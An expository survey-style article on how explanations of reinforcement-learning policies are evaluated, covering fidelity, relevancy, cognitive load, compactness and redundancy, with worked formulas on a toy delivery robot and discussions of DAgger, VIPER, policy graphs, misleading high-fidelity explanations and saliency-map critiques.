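# Measuring explanations of learned policies: fidelity, relevancy, cognitive load, compactness and redundancy

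## What is being explained, and where the five measures come from

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. Reinforcement learning produces agents that play games, steer robots and switch traffic lights. The rule such an agent follows is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's parameters what the agent will do next or why. Researchers therefore build explanations, such as a list of rules, a small decision tree, an image with the important regions highlighted, a selection of scenes or a sentence.

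Researchers judge these explanations by several measures, five of which matter here. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the behaviour it explains. Relevancy is how well it gives a particular audience the insight they need for their question. Cognitive load is the mental effort a reader needs to understand and use it. Compactness is how small it is. Redundancy is content that repeats other content or could be removed without loss.

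### States, actions, policies and return

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sets out the usual vocabulary. At each time step, an agent is in a state described by a set of features. It takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate outcome. The policy π is the rule that picks the action, so π(s) is the action the agent takes in state s. Some policies are random and instead give each action a probability.

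Return is the total reward an agent collects, and the agent learns by adjusting its policy through trial and error to increase it. Most definitions discount later rewards, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number no larger than 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Many explanation methods use two related quantities. Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterward, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows its policy from s onward, including the first action. The further apart the Q-values of the available actions are, the more expected return the agent can lose by choosing the wrong one.

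A toy delivery robot makes this concrete. Its state has three features: the battery is low or high, there is an obstacle ahead or the path is clear, and there is a load on board or there is none. That gives eight states. The robot has three actions: it can wait, move or recharge. Suppose that training has produced this policy:

| State | Battery | Obstacle | Load | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
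| 1 | high | yes | yes | wait |
| 2 | high | yes | no | wait |
| 3 | high | no | yes | move |
| 4 | high | no | no | move |
| 5 | low | yes | yes | recharge |
| 6 | low | yes | no | recharge |
| 7 | low | no | yes | move |
| 8 | low | no | no | recharge |

A low battery sends the robot to recharge except in state 7, where it has a load on board and nothing in its way, and it moves. The robot is a useful example because a reader can check any claim about it by hand, even though nobody needs an explanation of a table with eight rows. An agent that plays a video game from the screen has too many possible states to list in a table.

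### Forms of explanation

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a tree or a set of rules, that a researcher trains to imitate the policy and then uses to explain it. The researcher runs the policy, records the states it visits, and labels each state with the action the policy took. The surrogate then learns to predict the labels, as in ordinary classification. Saulières counts 34 works of this kind, half of which produce decision trees.

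An earlier survey with the same main title, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), describes how one such method, VIPER, chooses its training data. VIPER trains a sequence of trees on states that it samples according to V(s) minus the lowest Q-value in s, so most of a tree's training data comes from states where a mistake would reduce the return most. A surrogate learns only from states in the recorded runs, so it may go wrong in new ones. Milani and colleagues also point out that even a good surrogate is a different object from the policy it approximates.

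Highlighted inputs, or saliency maps, mark the parts of a state that affected the action. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues made them for Atari games by blurring one patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the policy's output changed. In state 7 of the robot example, the action changes from move to recharge if the load disappears or an obstacle appears, but stays the same if the battery fills up. Changing one feature at a time would therefore highlight load and obstacle but not battery, although the low battery is what makes the state puzzling. Viewers have to work out the explanation themselves, and Milani and colleagues, following Atrey and colleagues (2020), regard saliency maps as insufficient because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective.

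A policy summary shows selected scenes from the agent's behaviour. Amir and Amir (2018) score each state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, then pick high-scoring scenes that also differ from one another. VIPER samples by the same quantity if the agent always takes its highest-valued action. Such a summary favours moments where the agent could do very badly. Milani and colleagues consider this useful in high-stakes settings, but note that the scenes may be so far apart in time that a viewer cannot tell how they fit together.

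Text explanations are either filled-in templates or free-form text. Some free-form systems learn from people's written reasons for actions. Their explanations sound right because they follow human reasoning about the task, but nothing ties them to the process that produced the agent's action. Milani and colleagues warn that such rationalisations can raise trust without justifying it.

A less common form, the counterfactual explanation, gives the smallest change to the state that would have led to a different action. Another, reward decomposition, splits the reward into named parts, so that Q(s, a) becomes a sum of terms and a reader can see, for example, that an action scores well on speed and badly on safety. The designer has to choose the parts before training, so this form is not available for an agent that somebody else has already trained.

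All of these explanations can also be classified by scope and by when they arise. A local explanation accounts for one action in one state, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. The highlighted features of state 7 are local, and a tree that covers all eight states is global. An explanation is intrinsic if the policy itself has a readable form, and post hoc if it comes from a method applied to an existing policy. Saulières lists 54 works with readable policies, compared with the 34 that use surrogates. Fidelity is not an issue for an intrinsic explanation, because the explanation is the policy, but the effort of understanding it still matters. Milani and colleagues note that some readable formats demand considerable mental work from a user at the start, and suit cases where long-term use makes that work worthwhile.

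### Four explanations of the robot

Here are four global explanations of the robot's policy. A condition is one test on one feature, such as "battery is low", and "clear" means there is no obstacle.

Short rules:

- If the battery is low, recharge.
- If the battery is high and there is an obstacle, wait.
- If the battery is high and the path is clear, move.

Exact rules:

- If the battery is low and there is an obstacle, recharge.
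- If the battery is low and there is no load, recharge.
- If the path is clear and there is a load, move.
- If the battery is high and there is an obstacle, wait.
- If the battery is high and the path is clear, move.

Ordered list:

1. If the path is clear and there is a load, move.
2. Otherwise, if the battery is low, recharge.
3. Otherwise, if there is an obstacle, wait.
4. Otherwise, move.

Tree:

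```
battery?
  high: obstacle?
          yes: wait
          no:  move
  low:  obstacle?
          yes: recharge
          no:  load?
                 yes: move
                 no:  recharge
```

A reader can check the short rules and the exact rules in any order, and any rule whose conditions hold applies. The reader goes through the ordered list from the top and stops at the first line that fits, so a line applies only if no earlier line fits. In the tree, the reader answers one question at a time and follows a single branch to its end.

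If the robot's real policy is a neural network, all four are surrogates. The same four lines would be a built-in explanation if an engineer had installed the ordered list as the robot's controller, so a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether an explanation is a surrogate or built in.

### Where the measures come from

Three of the five measures, fidelity, relevancy and cognitive load, come from Milani and colleagues, who selected 49 published papers on explaining single agents out of 92 candidates. Fidelity is how faithful the explanation is to the true prediction. Relevancy, in a definition they take from Murdoch and colleagues (2019), is the ability of an explanation to produce insight for a particular audience in a domain. Cognitive load, which they take from Abdul and colleagues (2020), is the cognitive resources that a mental task requires. They add that relevancy and cognitive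 load are hard to turn into a procedure that yields a number. Their fourth key metric is performance, which is whatever score is standard for the task, usually return in reinforcement learning. Performance is a property of a policy, so it can be measured for an explanation that can act, such as a tree that controls a robot, but not for a saliency map.

Compactness and redundancy come from a review of explainable AI in general. For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. They sorted the ways of evaluating explanations under twelve properties. Six concern content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (how complicated the features in the explanation are).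 Three concern presentation: compactness, composition and confidence. Three concern the user: context, coherence and controllability.

Nauta and colleagues say an explanation should be compact, meaning sparse, short and not redundant, because human cognitive capacity is limited. They treat redundancy as one of three ways to measure compactness without users, not as a separate property. The other two are size and, for counterfactual explanations, how much of the input has to change. The review cites only three papers for redundancy, compared with 39 for size.

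The other measures fit the scheme less neatly. Relevancy corresponds roughly to context, which covers the user's needs and level of expertise. Cognitive load is not one of the twelve properties, but it is the reason for wanting compactness. Fidelity, the agreement between the outputs of the model and the explanation on the same inputs, falls under completeness, in a part that Nauta and colleagues call output-completeness. They distinguish it from correctness, which concerns whether the explanation reflects how the model works. The distinction matters for policies because a surrogate could reproduce every action of a network but compute each one differently.

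| Measure | What is compared with what | Are people needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity | The explanation's account of the policy, with what the policy does | No |
| Relevancy | The insight a given audience gets from the explanation, with the insight it needs for its question | Yes |
| Cognitive load | The mental effort one explanation costs its readers, with the effort another costs or with what readers can manage | Yes |
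| Compactness | The size of the explanation, with the size of another or with a fixed limit | No |
| Redundancy | Each part of the explanation, with the remaining parts | No |

These five measures are not an agreed standard. They overlap, since redundancy adds to size and size is one source of cognitive load, and other researchers use different categories. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) states that the field has no consensus on how to measure explainability. It uses three subjective measures (whether users can predict the agent, how confident users are, and how well a case study describes the agent) and three objective ones (performance, fidelity and robustness, meaning stability under disturbance). *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) divides evaluation into qualitative measures, which cover clarity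 and user-centred design, and quantitative measures, which cover fidelity and whether an explanation helps engineers to improve the agent. Neither scheme has a heading for compactness or redundancy.

The papers also disagree about how to classify the same measure. In one common test, people see an explanation and predict the agent's next action, and the researcher counts the correct answers. Qing and colleagues call this subjective assessment because it relies on human feedback. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call it an objective metric because it measures what people can do rather than what they think of the explanation. The second usage seems more helpful because it separates a person's opinion from their success, but readers have to check which meaning of "objective" a paper uses. Response time is also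 classified in two ways. Qing and colleagues mention it under user confidence, as a way to explore how complex an explanation is, while Gyevnar and Towers offer it as a noisy proxy for cognitive load, which is harder to measure.

Researchers also disagree on how to classify explanation methods. Saulières finds no consensus among surveys and adds a new taxonomy, based on what a method explains and how. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, a systematic review that covered ten earlier reviews and 189 studies, also adds a new taxonomy.

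The last column of the table helps to explain why some measures have more evidence than others. Only 12 of the 49 papers that Milani and colleagues surveyed included a user study, although they hold that relevancy and cognitive load cannot be properly evaluated without one. User studies are similarly uncommon across explainable AI. Nauta and colleagues found them in 22% of their 312 papers, and 23% of those studies recruited domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look reasonable. Quantitative evaluation became somewhat more common over the years of the review, while the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

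Three years after the survey by Milani and colleagues, Gyevnar and Towers still saw an overwhelming preference in XRL for measuring fidelity and performance. Performance may well account for most of that preference. Qing and colleagues tabulate 21 works whose agents have a readable form and how each was evaluated. All 21 report performance and describe the explanation in a case study. One reports fidelity, and one tests whether users can predict the agent. Many of these agents have built-in explanations, so there is no separate model against which to measure fidelity, but the table also includes VIPER, whose trees imitate a separate network.

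Papers that do recruit people mostly ask for opinions, such as how understandable an explanation seemed. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) reports that a small but growing number of papers ask users questions with right and wrong answers. In its own experiment, 100 participants had to identify the goal an agent was pursuing. The explanation with the highest accuracy also had the best user ratings, and with it, participants answered correctly 53.0% of the time. That figure is somewhat noisy because several participants wrote that the task or the explanations had confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening comprehension questions.

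## Fidelity measured by comparing actions

The simplest test of fidelity measures how often an explanation gives the same action as the policy. A researcher runs the policy, records each state it visits and the action it takes there, then checks whether the explanation gives the same action for that state. This only works for explanations that give an action, such as rules and trees, so researchers test saliency maps by removing or altering inputs instead.

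### Formulas for agreement

Let π(s) be the policy's action in state s, E(s) the explanation's action, and N the number of recorded states. The agreement rate is

agreement = (number of recorded states where E(s) = π(s)) / N

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses this definition of fidelity. In the robot example, the short rules match the policy in seven of the eight states, so they score 87.5% when each state is counted once. The mismatch is in state 7, where the robot moves under the policy but would recharge under the short rules. The exact rules, the ordered list and the tree all score 100%.

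Agreement can look high simply because the policy rarely does anything unusual. If the robot waits on only 2% of its steps, an explanation that never says "wait" can still score 98%. The F1 score deals with this by treating each action separately:

F1(a) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of states where the policy and the explanation both choose action a, FP the number where only the explanation chooses it, and FN the number where only the policy does. The explanation that never chooses to wait gets an F1 of 0 for waiting. Averaging F1 over the actions gives a rare action as much influence as a common one. The short rules score 1.00 for waiting, 0.86 for recharging and 0.80 for moving, an average of 0.89.

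*ReShap* (2026) reports action agreement for three kinds of surrogate, but omits one result for the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner because the recorded runs contained fewer than two distinct actions. A logistic regression can't be fitted to such a recording, and an explanation that the policy always takes the same action would match it perfectly.

A policy that gives each action a probability needs a distance between distributions. One choice is the total variation distance, which the researcher averages over the recorded states:

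D(s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − E(a|s)|

If the policy waits with probability 0.6 and moves with probability 0.4, while the explanation always waits, the distance is 0.4. Comparing only the most likely actions would show perfect agreement.

When actions are numbers, such as the force a motor applies, requiring exact matches is unrealistic. *ORCAID* (2026), which extracts rules from such policies, uses the mean squared error between the rules' actions and the policy's on test data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same error and R², which measures how well the surrogate's actions track the policy's. Its surrogate is a tree that can only choose from a fixed set of forces, while the policy can output any value, so even the best possible tree would have some error.

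Other explanations give values instead of actions. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, apply reward decomposition to controllers for computer systems, predicting the future return from each part of the reward. For a controller that picks the quality of a streamed video, the parts are picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. The reward must already be a sum of such parts, but the controller needs no retraining. For each part c, the fidelity measure is

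FD(c) = ‖Q_c − Pred(Q_c)‖

Q_c is the expected return from that part, Pred(Q_c) is the explanation's prediction, and the bars stand for the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared errors. Lower is better, unlike with an agreement rate. Nobody can calculate Q_c exactly, because it depends on future network conditions, so Patel and colleagues estimate it by running the controller on recorded network data kept out of training.

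A small error in the values can put the actions in the wrong order. If two actions are worth 10.0 and 9.9, an error of 0.2 in one of them can reverse their order, while shifting both by 5 in the same direction does not.

### Which states the researcher samples

Agreement is an average, so it depends on how often each state appears in the recording. If d(s) is the share of visits that go to state s, then

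agreement = Σ d(s) · [1 if E(s) = π(s), otherwise 0]

The short rules are wrong in one state only, and their score can still be almost anything:

| Share of visits to state 7 | Agreement of the short rules |
| --- | --- |
| 12.5% (all states equally often) | 87.5% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 30% | 70% |

Two fidelity scores are comparable only if they come from similar recordings, even when both are for the same explanation. With the same policy and rules, a robot that makes short trips from its charger might spend 1% of its time in state 7, and a robot on long routes might spend 30%.

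No choice of states is neutral. Sampling states from the policy's own runs gives the most weight to routine situations. Counting every state equally avoids this but gives weight to states that may never occur. A reader who wants to know about emergencies would need a separate score for emergency states.

### Why a surrogate drifts away from the policy's states

The policy's own runs are an especially poor test of the surrogate if it will act by itself, because one mistake may take it to a state that the policy seldom or never visits, where it is more likely to make another.

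Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Suppose that a surrogate disagrees with the policy in a share ε of the states the policy visits, that a run lasts T steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

extra cost of running the surrogate ≤ T²ε

One factor of T appears because the first mistake can come at any of T steps, and the other because everything after that mistake can go wrong too. With 99% agreement and runs of 100 steps, T²ε is 100, the largest total loss a run can have. So in the worst case, 99% agreement on the policy's states guarantees nothing about how the surrogate will do alone. In many tasks the loss grows more slowly, but in some it does grow with the square of T.

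Ross and colleagues saw this kind of failure in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so its runs never showed Mario standing right against one. A controller that had learned only from those runs often got stuck in that position, and more recordings of the expert did not help.

Their solution is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which works in rounds:

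1. Record the expert and train a learner on the recording.
2. Let the learner act, and ask the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new learner, and repeat from step 2.
4. At the end, keep the learner that does best in validation.

In a racing game, the DAgger controller no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of training, each of which added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. A controller that learned only from the expert's laps did not improve with more data. The expert was a person, who had to supply all the answers. When the expert is a neural network, the answers are easy to get, since a researcher can feed it any state and read off the action.

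Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared these ways of training on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, producing about 40,000 small policies that imitate neural networks. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger gave higher returns than training on the network's own runs.

A researcher can measure fidelity better by also running the surrogate and checking how often its actions match the policy's in the states it reaches. If this agreement rate is much lower than the rate in the states the policy reaches, the surrogate's mistakes are taking it to states where it matches the policy less often.

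### Weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff, where DAgger counts a swerve toward the edge the same as any other departure from the expert's steering.

VIPER, the tree-building method from the previous section, is a response to this problem. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, collect data in the same way as DAgger, but before they train each tree they resample the data so that each state appears in proportion to

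w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

This is the difference in return between the best and worst actions in s. Suppose that in state 7 of the robot example, moving is worth 10, recharging 8 and waiting 7. In state 5, where the battery is low and there is an obstacle, recharging is worth 6, waiting 2 and moving −20, because the robot would hit the obstacle. The weights are then 3 for state 7 and 26 for state 5. If the robot visits both equally often, state 5 appears almost nine times as often in VIPER's training data. A tree with room for only a few tests, if it can't get both states right, will probably get state 7 wrong.

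The weight is based on the worst action, which may not be the one the surrogate takes. Under the short rules, the action in state 7 is to recharge, which loses 10 − 8 = 2, not 3. Bastani and colleagues also define the loss from the surrogate's actual action, V(s) − Q(s, E(s)). They prove that the average of this loss over the states the surrogate itself visits, multiplied by the number of steps, equals the return the surrogate loses compared with the policy. Each term is the return lost by letting the surrogate choose once and then handing control back to the policy, and these losses add up to the whole difference. A fidelity measure therefore also measures performance if it weights every disagreement by its loss and samples states from the surrogate's own runs, whereas a plain agreement rate computed from the policy's recordings does neither.

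Measuring how much each disagreement harms performance requires Q-values, which some training algorithms do not produce. Kohler and colleagues point out that the widely used PPO is one of them. For policies that give action probabilities but no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the log probabilities instead.

The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On a version of the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER focuses on getting the critical states right. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that they perform poorly when no tree of a reasonable size resembles the policy.

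### Fidelity is not performance

Bastani and colleagues also construct a case in which ranking two surrogates by agreement puts them in the wrong order. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 199 squares. A trapdoor one square before the left end leads to a prize of 300, and the right end has a prize of slightly less than 300. The best policy walks left and takes the trapdoor.

- A surrogate that always goes left agrees with this policy on 99 of its 100 steps. It walks past the trapdoor and earns nothing.
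- A surrogate that always goes right agrees on only 1 of its 100 steps, the last one. It earns almost the full 300.

The example is artificial, but the authors found a milder version of the first failure in a real experiment. They extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified Pong, and the tree earned a perfect score in test games. They then used a program to check every possible starting position and found one where the paddle swings back and forth near the edge and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault. An agreement rate measured on the same kind of games could easily have missed it, as the test games did.

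High returns are also weak evidence of fidelity because some tasks are easy. In cart-pole, where an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, Bastani and colleagues got a perfect score from a tree with a single test. Many different controllers could presumably do equally well, so the score is a poor measure of how often this tree and the network choose the same action.

A surrogate can outperform the policy it imitates. In the SILVER study, one decision tree did, and the researchers chose that tree to show to participants. Better performance is useful in a controller, but it can make the tree a worse explanation. A tree that performs better must differ from the policy somewhere, and it may leave out mistakes that a reader needs to know about.

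Reporting both action error and performance avoids confusing them. *ORCAID* reports the ratio of the surrogate's reward to the policy's separately from the error in the surrogate's actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* also reports the error separately, alongside how often its tree keeps a system balanced for 1,000 steps and the average return over 50 runs.

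### Running an explanation as a second agent

Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning*, tested an explanation by using it to choose actions. The task was again to balance a pole on a cart, this time for 200 steps. The explanation was a policy graph, which groups states by simple descriptions, such as "pole falling left" or "cart near the middle", and records how often the agent takes each action in each group. A person can use the graph to predict what the agent will do in a given state. The researchers built a second agent that always takes the predicted action.

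At first the second agent often dropped the pole. Climent and colleagues concluded that the trained agent had learned to recognise when a pole leans to one side but stays stable because the cart is moving, and that their ten descriptions missed this case. They added two descriptions to cover it, and the second agent became much better. Human readers might not have noticed this gap in the explanation.

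They chose not to count matching actions directly. The graph works with a few rough categories while the network works with exact numbers, so they expected frequent small differences that would not matter in the long run. Instead they compared the success rates of five agents, using 105 trained networks:

| Who chooses each action | Runs that reached 200 steps |
| --- | --- |
| The trained network | 78.65% |
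| The graph | 78.16% |
| The network or the graph, at random | 72.95% |
| The network or a random action | 5.54% |
| Always a random action | 0.00% |

The row for the mixture of network and graph is the most informative, because the graph's choices have to fit with the network's in the middle of a run. The result for random actions shows how badly a run can go when the choices don't fit. The mixture's result still doesn't prove fidelity, since two unrelated controllers that both balance the pole well might also mix well.

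The graph matched the network less closely in single runs, although it looks almost perfect in the first two rows of the table. All the agents faced the same random starting conditions, so the researchers could compare the graph and the network run by run. The correlation was only 0.26 for how much the cart moved, and 0.55 for the effect on the pole. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph describes the network's general strategy but may not explain its behaviour in every case.

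### Scoring one action at a time

An overall score also does not tell readers which actions an explanation gets right. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn logical rules from recorded runs. One of their rules for a warehouse robot says to go forward if the robot is carrying nothing and a shelf that is ready for delivery stands at most one cell to the north. For each action a, they compute an activation rate:

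activation(a) = (steps where the agent takes a and the rules give a) / (steps where the agent takes a)

When each state of the delivery robot is counted once, the short rules score 100% for waiting, 100% for recharging and 67% for moving. These separate scores are more helpful than the overall score of 87.5% because they show that the rules miss some of the states in which the robot moves.

The formula ignores steps where the rules give an action that the agent does not take. Since several rules can apply at once, a rule set that allowed every action in every state would always score 100%. The learning method guards against such rules because each training example also lists the actions the agent did not take. The activation rate itself does not penalise them, although F1 would.

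In a simulated warehouse where two agents deliver shelves, the rate for the rules as a whole rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Veronese and colleagues describe this overall rate as a sum of the rates for single actions, so it could exceed 100% and is hard to compare with an agreement rate. The separate rates are easier to interpret. The rate for loading a shelf grew considerably during training, while those for moving and turning hardly changed. The researchers suggest this is because an agent can replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns, but no other action can replace loading.

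They also applied the finished rules to recordings from other warehouses. The rates fell, especially on larger grids, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high. The rates again depend on which states are sampled, and here that is useful because it shows which rules might still hold in a new setting.

A low activation rate does not always mean a rule is bad. In a second game, one agent's rates for moving up and down fell to zero. The researchers concluded that this happened because the agent had almost stopped moving in those directions, which left few examples to learn a rule from.

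### Scoring written explanations

A written explanation cannot choose actions unless somebody first turns it into rules, so researchers have given fidelity a different meaning for text. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, asked language models to explain single actions in the pole-balancing task and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The prompt contained the state, the action and a list of how much each feature had contributed to the network's choice. The researchers then gave each explanation two scores from 0 to 2:

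- Soundness is whether the text correctly describes what the action does and how it serves the agent's goal.
- Fidelity is whether the text names the features that contributed most. If the craft's tilt and its rotation mattered most and the text mentions only the tilt, it gets a 1.

These are some of the average scores for Lunar Lander, based on 15 states and three runs:

| Model and method | Soundness | Fidelity |
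| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, step-by-step prompt | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, after training on 500 example explanations per game | 1.90 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, with rounds of criticism and revision | 1.84 | 1.69 |
| o1-preview, step-by-step prompt | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All of these models date from 2024, and the best of them already had nothing left to gain on this test.

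The fidelity scores are less informative than they look. The prompt already lists each feature's contribution, so the score mostly measures whether the model passed on that list. Under the scoring rules, any text with a soundness of 0 also gets a fidelity of 0, which helps explain why the two columns are so similar. The score also doesn't measure whether the list is accurate. If the list is wrong about what influenced the network, a text that repeats it faithfully is also wrong.

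Belouadah and colleagues also tried to automate the scoring with a panel of three language models. For Lunar Lander, the panel gave exactly the same fidelity score as the human experts for 72% of the explanations.

### The same actions for different reasons

Even perfect agreement between the actions of an explanation and a policy doesn't show how the policy chooses its actions. For example, Milani and colleagues object when researchers convert a neural network with memory into a small state machine (a diagram of a few states with arrows between them) and then treat the two as equivalent.

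Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. Their proof uses two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value. The model outputs yes if x₂ is at least 0, and the explanation uses the same rule with x₁ in place of x₂. The two agree on every case, but if people would object to the use of x₂ and approve of x₁, the explanation misleads them by hiding that the model uses x₂.

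The same thing could happen to the delivery robot. Suppose a lamp on the robot lights up whenever there is a load on board, and the network has learned to look at the lamp. A rule that mentions the load would match every recorded action until the lamp broke, and nobody could have found the difference in recordings made before then.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations fool people. They used a model, built from records of about 32,000 defendants, that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features such a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

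The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. They built it from readable rules so they could show some students the model itself. They also created three explanations of it, all with similar fidelity. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

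| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity cannot account for these differences. The explanations in the second and last rows differ by less than one percentage point in fidelity, while trust goes from 10% to 88%. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but it evidently did not help much.

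The groups had only about ten people each, and 9.1% corresponds to one person in eleven. The paper's headline figure, that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the most misleading explanation, is therefore very imprecise, although a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The researchers also designed the explanations to mislead, so the study shows that high-fidelity explanations can mislead people, but not how often ordinary ones do. The model was a classifier, not a policy learned by reinforcement learning, but the argument depends only on correlated features, which an agent's states often have too.

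The six remaining students could explore different explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model.

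## Fidelity measured by changing what the policy sees

Explanations that choose no action, such as saliency maps, need a different test from the agreement rate. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual one, which has two parts:

1. Remove or alter what the explanation marks as important, run the policy again, and record the change in action or return. A faithful explanation should produce a large change.
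2. Do the same to what the explanation marks as unimportant. Little should change.

### Computing the score

Let K be a set of features and s_K the state s with those features altered. Over N recorded states,

change(K) = (number of recorded states where π(s_K) ≠ π(s)) / N

The set K can differ from state to state because a local explanation marks different features in each. A fair comparison of two explanations requires altering the same number of features for both, since altering more features usually changes more actions.

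For the delivery robot, altering a feature means switching it to its other value. If each state counts once, the scores are:

| Feature altered | States where the action changes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 75% |
| Obstacle | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 75% |
| Load | 7, 8 | 25% |

Altering the load changes the action only when the battery is low and the path is clear.

State 7, where the robot moves despite a low battery, shows why the test needs both halves. An explanation that marks only the load passes the first half, because switching the load makes the robot recharge. But it fails the second half, because switching the other two features makes the robot wait, so the explanation has left something out. An explanation that marks both load and obstacle passes both halves, because switching those two makes the robot recharge and switching the battery leaves it moving.

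The score can also use return instead of actions:

drop in return = return with the true inputs − return with the altered inputs

With the Q-values from the previous section, hiding the load in state 7 makes the robot recharge instead of moving, which lowers the expected return by 2. Hiding the obstacle in state 5 makes it drive into the obstacle, which lowers the expected return by 26. Each changes one action, so the first formula counts them equally. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) also measures a feature's contribution to the agent's performance separately from its contribution to the action.

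### Removing time steps and training examples

Some explanations identify important time steps instead of important inputs, and Cheng and colleagues describe two methods that do this. StateMask trains a second network to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones while keeping the final reward unchanged. Steps where a random action leaves that reward unchanged count as unimportant. EDGE fits a statistical model to recorded runs and estimates which steps the final reward depends on, so the quality of the recordings limits the quality of its estimates.

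Researchers test either method by forcing the agent to take different actions at the steps the method marks as important. The same procedure works as an attack on the agent. Disrupting 10% of the steps can reduce the reward substantially, and attacks guided by higher-fidelity explanations do more damage. The test is somewhat circular for StateMask, which already finds unimportant steps in nearly the same way, by randomising actions and watching the reward.

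An explanation can also point to training examples. *D'BEAST* (2026) explains a driving agent's decision by the logged bad experiences that led to it. If the explanation is right, removing those experiences should make the agent choose the alternative the explanation is about, and not some third action. As a control, the researchers remove the same number of other bad experiences at random, which should leave the decision unchanged. This tests whether those particular experiences mattered or whether removing any group of that size would have had the same effect.

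### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Researchers drew conclusions from saliency maps well before they had tests like these. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, 46 claims in all. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues saw no way to refute it.

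They then tested three claims of their own. Instead of altering pixels, they altered the game itself and let it draw a normal screen:

- In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a popular belief is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. The map did highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, the highlighting became weaker or stronger depending on the position, which it should not do if the agent recognises tunnels.
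- In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it or set it to random numbers. The agent's reward changed by different amounts, while the highlighting of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the two changes was between 0.04 and 0.27.
- Also in Amidar, enemies close to the player looked more salient to people watching. Moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on how salient they were.

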